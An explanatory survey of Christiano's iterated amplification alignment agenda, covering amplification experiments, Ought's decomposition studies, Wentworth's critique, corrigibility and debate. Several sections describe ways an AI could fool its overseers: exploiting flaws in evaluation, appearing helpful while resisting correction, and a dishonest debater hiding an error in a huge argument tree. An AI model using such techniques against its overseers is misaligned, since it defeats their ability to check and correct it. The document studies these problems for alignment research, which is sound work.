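Ordinary training rewards good average performance, so a model can score very well and still behave arbitrarily badly on rare or unfamiliar inputs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a later post, takes up Christiano's proposal to require only "acceptable" behaviour in every case. This standard is low, but chosen so that people can be happy with a model that always meets it and also earns high reward on average. A model might misinterpret a strange request and still behave acceptably, as long as it doesn't try to seize control of something.

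The sequence offers three techniques for reaching that standard. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model fails, and developers train the model on those inputs. The amplified team could serve as the adversary, since it should be smarter than the model it is testing. In verification, developers try to prove mathematically that a model meets some specification on every input in a given range. Transparency researchers try to work out what a model is computing, which could expose a harmful tendency before anyone finds an input that triggers it.

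Shah thought all of these would be difficult to scale up with guarantees. An adversary has to find every way the model could fail, because a single missed failure could cause a catastrophe. Verification needs a precise specification, and alignment research exists partly because nobody can precisely specify what people want. He added that even if researchers solved every problem they were then working on, he could not explain how this would make an agent trained by iterated amplification robust.

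Christiano hoped that if the team kept failing to find inputs that made the agent behave harmfully, people could conclude that the agent was benign at most training steps. Another reader replied that if "most" means 99%, a run of more than a hundred steps could still include a harmful agent. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano was optimistic about all three techniques, while researchers at MIRI were pessimistic.

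### Judging what the overseer cannot see

Even a robust agent needs a good objective, and the difficulty of providing one is partly practical. An agent can't learn by trial and error from consequences that take 40 years to arrive, so the overseer's score has to include a forecast of them. Such forecasts are very noisy. For example, an overseer deciding whether Alice should drink a cup of coffee could estimate her happiness a year later with and without it, but the error in each estimate would be much larger than the difference between them. Christiano therefore suggests asking the overseer to compare the two actions directly. Two agents can then each propose an action and be rewarded by how much the overseer prefers it to the other's.

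He considers informed oversight much harder. An overseer sometimes can't judge a result without knowing how the agent produced it. Suppose an agent is asked to paint an original picture. If it looked up other paintings in an external memory, the overseer can check which ones. If it memorised them during training, the knowledge is somewhere in its network, and without new techniques for finding it, the overseer could give a copied painting full marks for originality.

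One reader proposed giving a low score to any action the overseer can't understand. This would limit the agent to what the overseer can follow, though the next round of amplification could raise that limit. But some actions reliably work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Christiano's example is an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse, but always refusing would permanently rule out many useful things the AI could do. If more amplification doesn't make such arguments understandable, the overseer has to give up either safety or competitiveness.

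A smarter overseer might catch an agent planning to deceive it, but a commenter described a case with no such plan. Training may favour a line of thought on an unrelated topic only because it happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Watching for hostile intentions won't help, because the agent has none. Another commenter suggested keeping a history of the model's development, so that the overseer could look for such flaws and retrain from just before they appeared. This would still fail if an easily reached strategy fooled the overseer without ever looking suspicious.

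### Making the team stronger and safer

In *Capability amplification* (2019), Christiano asks for a procedure that uses one policy to build a better one. A policy here is any rule for turning inputs into outputs. The procedure can take a day to do what the original policy does in a second, because only the quality of the result matters.

In his example, a system can't determine alone whether table salt or sugar is more soluble in water, but a person and the system together can. The person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. It answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

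The harder question is whether repeated improvement gets stuck. Christiano defines an obstruction as a dividing line between policies where amplification can't raise any policy below the line to the level of one above it. He proposes looking for obstructions and better procedures at the same time, since each obstruction shows what a procedure would have to overcome. One he raises resembles Yudkowsky's objection about calculus: people who have never encountered calculus must together write a very good textbook on general relativity, with one day each. Christiano says this "sounds like a hard problem." He judges capability amplification less tractable than his other research problems and better suited to philosophers than to machine-learning researchers. That judgment surprised one reader who had come to it through the rest of the sequence.

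The team also has to withstand attacks. *Security amplification* is the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. He hopes a large group can break a big query into simpler pieces, so that each agent handles only simple messages and an attacker has fewer ways to corrupt it.

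Christiano's preferred design for both purposes was meta-execution. Each worker in the team gets a small task and short messages, which can include references to material the worker hasn't read. The worker can ask questions about that material and pass the references on, so the team can handle a long document without anyone reading it whole. Langlois attacked this kind of design in the prize-winning comment.

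Another commenter worried about a variant in which workers can return to a helper they have already consulted. Once the model is smarter than the human, the human may do best by giving the whole problem to one copy again and again. The team would then be a single strong model thinking for a long time under a weaker person's supervision, with no division of the work. The commenter expected that telling the human to avoid this would make the system more secure but less capable.

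### Corrigibility

Since neither training nor amplification will be perfect, Christiano looks for a property that can persist despite errors. He calls an agent corrigible if it helps people stay informed and in control, including by helping them find and correct its mistakes. In a conversation, this means being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions.

Christiano expects corrigibility to survive because an agent can be wrong about many of a person's preferences and still know that the person doesn't want to be deceived or lose control. An agent that orders the wrong lunch can still report what it ordered and accept a correction. He therefore describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an agent that starts close enough to corrigible will help people make it and its successors more corrigible. If he is right, people would correct some errors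 between rounds instead of passing them all on. Cotra's warning about proxies would also matter less, because people could correct an almost-right goal before the agent pursued it to a disastrous extreme.

The argument assumes that training gets the agent into the basin. A model that only appears helpful, like the one Christiano feared in the unaligned benchmark, has no reason to help people fix its goals. A broad basin also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* develops a similar idea, the "Basin of Good Deference", for AIs that people trust to manage the creation of later AIs. Those AIs would have to be wise and competent as well as aligned, and each generation would have to improve on the last in all three respects.

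### How demanding should the research be?

Christiano wants alignment methods to be secure, competitive and scalable. A secure method works even under adversarial conditions. No input should lead the AI to actively try to hurt people, at least while people physically control its hardware and training. He thinks experiments alone can't establish this, so researchers also need arguments. A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. This requirement probably rules out hand-written reward functions.

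Christiano admits that perhaps no method can meet all three demands. If none can, he wants researchers to understand clearly why, so that they can aim for something less ambitious and society can prepare for imperfect solutions. He also thinks strict standards protect researchers from their own optimism. They can fairly easily see that a method gives up some competitiveness, but predicting how much is very hard, so anyone who settles for "probably good enough" may well guess wrong.

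Shah liked the research directions but was less sure about the demands. He argued that even if the demands are impossible to meet, it may be very hard to find that out. Researchers could spend years trying to guarantee robustness without succeeding or finding a fundamental obstacle, while the AI systems people built turned out robust enough never to fail catastrophically. Most of that work would then have been useless. Shah said his objection came from pessimism about conceptual thinking, which seemed to him the main way anyone could discover such an obstacle. Framing the objection this way made him less confident in it, because he could think of a few cases where conceptual thinking had been very important.

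## How has the scheme fared in experiments and later research?

The first experiments appeared in October 2018 in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a paper included in the sequence. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a model to learn only from a team that included the model itself. They wanted to see whether such training could be stable and efficient without external scoring of the answers.

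### Five puzzles with an automated expert

Training ran four processes at once. An expert H took a question, asked the model X a fixed number of subquestions, and combined X's replies into an answer. A second model, H′, learned from these transcripts to imitate H. H′ and X together answered many more questions, and X learned to give those answers directly. Using H′ kept the expert's workload small, because H only had to show how to split questions and combine answers.

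H was a hand-written program, with a splitting rule for each of five puzzles:

| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* repeats of one shuffle? | Do half the repeats, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of *x*, given definitions such as *x* = *f*(*y*, *z*)? | Find *y* and *z*, then look up *f* | 6,000 |
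| Wildcard search | What do the values of *f* add up to over all strings that match `0**1**`? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing *x*? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from *s* to *t*? | Find the first step, then the remaining distance, and add one | 24,000 |

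In the first puzzle, let σ(*x*) be the position to which one shuffle moves the item at position *x*. For 13 shuffles, H uses

σ¹³(*x*) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(*x*))).

To find where 13 shuffles take the item, H asks X where six shuffles take it, asks again from that position, and looks up the last shuffle. At first X's replies are random, so they don't help. But H can work out three shuffles from lookups alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer questions about six shuffles by asking X about three twice. Once X has learned six, H and X together can handle 13. X ends up answering directly, and may use a quite different method from the one H used to teach it.

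X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to H. Christiano and his co-authors expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question, because the team had to produce each answer before X could learn from it, but this was far less than the tenfold slowdown that Christiano considered almost certainly fatal.

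The result partly addresses the worry that the loop would drift without an independent check, such as who won a game of Go. Training worked even though X never saw the correct answers to the main questions. But the program's rules for splitting questions were sound and its lookups always returned the truth, and a person advising on economic policy would lack both advantages. The loop also lost some accuracy at each level. X was always less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was slightly less accurate on harder questions than X was on the easier questions that those depended on.

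OpenAI left people out of the experiments because they would complicate them, so Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results did not show whether humans can split up interesting real-world tasks. The experiments also did not train X to maximise a learned reward, which the researchers expected many important applications to require. The results are evidence about the model's ability rather than its alignment, because tasks involving shuffles and paths give a model little opportunity to pursue the wrong goals.

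The paper does argue that real tasks can be split. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, copies of X could separately estimate costs, forecast demand and look for risks, and a person could weigh their findings. The division of labour doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do even 10% better than one, X has something to learn from them. By simple arithmetic, though, a 10% gain improves X from round to round only if training loses less than about 9% of the team's ability.

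### Can people split up hard problems?

Ought tested this with human participants. Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay* describes a late 2018 experiment in which 103 programmers took turns on mathematical coding problems. Each player had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to somebody who hadn't seen them. The players started 40 problems and solved four.

The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, so the relay looks inefficient. However, 15 of the problems never had more than five players, and few players had much practice. Goldhaber and Evans didn't compare the two approaches rigorously, so they conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone.

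One participant sometimes spent the whole ten minutes reading a ten-page document. Progress came more easily when an earlier player had left a clear, self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 players failed to find a mistake in a single line of code. These results fit the earlier prediction that ten minutes is too short for people to absorb what they need. But relay players worked one after another on a shared problem, whereas IDA would have them hand separate pieces to helpers.

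Ought's later experiments used such trees. At first, participants split up a task to complete it, but in March 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the evaluation of finished answers. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the switch. Even moderately interesting tasks needed enormous trees, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Evaluation also supplies a reward for training, whereas an imperfect imitator can't learn from a demonstration alone which mistakes are worse.

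In one game, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read only 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a smaller game with a new judge. The experts couldn't lie about quotations from the review, so the judges could rely on those.

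Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. Participants tended to find tricks suited to this particular game, and a single avoidable mistake could let the dishonest expert win. In one tree, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without producing an answer.

Ought then tried a simpler design using Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert made a claim about a review and supported it with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step. Ought (2020) accepted a claim only if the judges' combined ratings supported every step. The analysis covered 49 claims, of which 24 were true and 25 false.

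Without any evidence, the judges were right 55% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. One layer of evidence raised this to 65%, and two layers to 69%. With two layers, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. Accepting so few false claims would be useful for a cautious overseer, but Ought chose the rules for combining ratings after seeing the data. Other reasonable rules lowered the two-layer accuracy to 59% or 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and it was unclear from the data whether the second layer helped.

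One failure involved a false claim that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were older, since one had graduated from college, but that evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. Because no judge saw the whole review, each could reason sensibly about the available evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

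Ought hoped that larger trees and better instructions would help. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to these discussions, called the results inconclusive in a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) and asked whether any updates had followed.

### Wentworth's case against decomposition

In a 2022 essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth judged the evidence much more harshly. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and argued that anyone who had worked at a company would have expected the relay to fail. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth said that the essay gave a one-sided statement of his intuitions and that his considered views were usually kinder.

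That participant's account claims more than the published results show. For one problem, Goldhaber and Evans describe players quickly building on one another's work and reaching the correct answer. The experiment gave little support to the assumption IDA needs, since mostly inexperienced players succeeded in four of 40 attempts, but it doesn't show that larger, better-organised groups would fail.

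Wentworth's stronger argument is that ordinary organisations struggle to split problems well because this requires people who understand how the pieces interact, and such people are scarce. Wei Dai objected that companies also suffer because their members want different things and good coordinators are expensive. He argued that HCH would have neither problem, since its members could share one goal and the tree could contain any number of coordinators. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

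Another commenter described engineering projects where the best way to fix a laser problem was to change an algorithm. Ten engineers could manage this by constantly explaining things to one another. The commenter thought the project would collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced them.

Wentworth also worried about persuasive messages. Suppose a worker deep in the tree ignores the assigned question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is convincing enough, other workers will pass it up whether or not it is true. With exponentially many workers, the messages that reach the top may be the ones best at spreading, even if everyone means well. Christiano had already listed this kind of pressure among his unsolved problems.

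The dispute depends partly on what decomposition has to achieve. The 2018 paper requires only that teamwork help at all, and many human teams clearly meet that standard. Wentworth requires that people be able to split most important problems well. Christiano demands that the scheme be competitive, so it is hard for him to accept the lower standard.

In 2021, Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which people without expert knowledge use a model that has it, and researchers compare their results with those of human experts. Wentworth expected poor results from this too. He compared the setup to a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but must rely on a lawyer to write it, and thought an owner who was also a legal expert would usually get a better contract. One commenter answered that sandwiching doesn't assume any particular way of dividing the work and is better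 understood as a test for many methods of oversight.

### Knowledge that an overseer can't reach

In 2021, a reader of the sequence's preface asked whether anyone was still pursuing iterated amplification. Christiano replied that it was still a plausible way to train superhuman systems, though nobody had fully worked it out, and he named two limits on what it could achieve. He had discussed some of these issues before 2018, but it wasn't clear then whether they would require small adjustments or fundamental changes.

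The first limit is what he calls inaccessible information. Suppose developers train a model to predict what Alice will say. They can check its predictions against her words, and the model may become accurate by representing what she is thinking. But they can't check its answers to the question "What is Alice thinking?" If they train it to give plausible and consistent answers, it may learn to answer from that representation, or it may learn to give whatever answers the trainers will find most believable, and both strategies can pass every test.

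Dividing the question among many helpers may not solve this. A model may have learned from millions of examples that a certain tone of voice means Alice is unhappy, without any chain of reasoning that people could follow. If the amplified team never produces that knowledge, the next model can't learn it from them. In the sequence's terms, this is an obstruction that amplification may never get past.

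Christiano thinks such knowledge could be very important in competition. He imagines a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. It would neglect its code, its research and its customers' goodwill until its rivals overtook it. Overseers who can use only what they can check might lose in the same way to AI systems that use everything they know. He therefore doubted that amplification could be a complete solution, but at the time he still considered it the best concrete strategy to develop further.

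### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Experiments with debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers before a human judge, revealed the second limit. Like amplification, debate breaks a big question into smaller ones, and Christiano expected that either both approaches would work or neither would. Researchers hoped that an honest debater could point the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument, even if nobody could read the whole argument.

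Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, an enormous number that has prime factors nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, chooses a suitable number *X*, and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than *X*.

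At least one of these statements must be false, but a debater who could always identify a false one could also factor the number. The honest debater can therefore only say that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound proof, so the complaint doesn't help the judge.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. If an argument has a million steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks a hundred of them has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of finding the error.

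Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool anyone, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. But as far as they could tell, someone could build such arguments for every physics question they studied, including problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. The method is to pick a relevant statement that would be true about half the time if the main claim were false, argue that it supports the claim, and defend it in the same way. Repeating this hides the error in a large tree of reasonable-looking steps.

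IDA faces the same difficulty when a team splits a question into parts that its model can't answer reliably. A good split and a bad one may look equally sensible until someone examines the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust arguments too long to read, but perhaps only if the arguments are small compared with the computation used in training. This limit is much tighter than HCH's endless tree suggested.

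### Proposed repairs

Imitative generalisation was meant to help with knowledge that a model gains from data. Suppose developers have billions of past records and want forecasts that nobody can check for many years. Directly training a model on the records may produce one that forecasts in some way people can't trust. Instead, developers would search for a set of notes, *z*, that would let a person predict the records well. In simplified form, the search maximises

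log *P*(*z*) + log *P*(records | *z*),

where *P*(*z*) is how plausible people find the notes, and the second term measures how well people who use the notes would predict the records. People, or models that imitate them, would then use the same notes for the new forecasts. The machine would do the work of learning from the data, while human judgement would decide how to apply the lessons to questions without known answers.

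Useful notes might be far too long for anyone to read, so people would again need AI help to use and judge them. Christiano saw imitative generalisation as a continuation of iterated amplification, with very similar assumptions and much the same limit on its abilities. By 2021 he was concentrating on the hardest cases, which the method didn't solve without a lot of further work.

He also mentioned recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge results after the fact. A model could then use knowledge its overseers don't share, as long as the results look good. This relaxes the limit on the model's ability but creates a new danger, because a group of weaker systems has to restrain a stronger one whose plans they may not understand.

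Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, responds to the problem of hidden flaws. One AI, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then has to challenge one of those probabilities as too high or too low. In the RSA example, the estimator might give each statement a 50% chance of being true, and a prover that doesn't know where the factors are would struggle to show that either figure was wrong.

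If small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much, and the protocol's other assumptions hold, an honest estimator needs only about as much computing power as the prover. The protocol therefore gives a principled way to stop a dishonest prover from winning by hiding a flaw, but it doesn't guarantee that every true answer has an argument stable enough for an honest prover to use. This is also a theoretical result about debate, so it doesn't establish how well people and models would handle such arguments in practice.

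### Has anyone run the full loop?

No laboratory appears to have reported running IDA as Cotra describes it, with a person directing one generation of AI helpers after another on tasks beyond human ability. The 2018 experiments ran the loop without people. Ought did study people, but didn't complete the loop. Testing the parts separately can't show whether errors would build up over many rounds when they work together.

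Cotra had to assume that the first assistant would be skilled at imitation, which is much easier to accept now that current models far exceed the skill she assumed. In 2019, a system that Ought built with the language model GPT-2 split up estimation problems the way humans did only 15% of the time. Better models make the experiment more practical, but their ability alone doesn't show that a team of them would stay aligned or that the team's successor would inherit only its good qualities.

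### How readers received the texts

Jan Leike, who was then at DeepMind and had helped develop recursive reward modelling, named Cotra's post and the 2018 paper as the clearest accounts of Christiano's aims, but said he still wasn't sure how they fitted into Christiano's wider agenda. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah called the paper his new favourite explanation of iterated amplification, but noted that it left out much of Christiano's thinking.

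Nguyen wrote *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* because people outside the research were often confused about it. Christiano's comments on her draft show that even a careful reader could easily misunderstand the agenda. She wrote that IDA was meant to prevent catastrophic mistakes, and he replied that it was meant only to prevent intentional catastrophic actions. She also wrote that he believed corrigibility implies alignment, and he replied that he might well have said so but didn't really think it.

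The ideas also reached newcomers through reading lists and courses. The reader who asked Christiano about the scheme's status had found the sequence through a guide to starting alignment research. Wentworth complained in 2022 that the AGI Safety Fundamentals course had a whole section on splitting up problems but, as far as he knew, didn't mention Ought's experiment, in which people had trouble making decomposition work.
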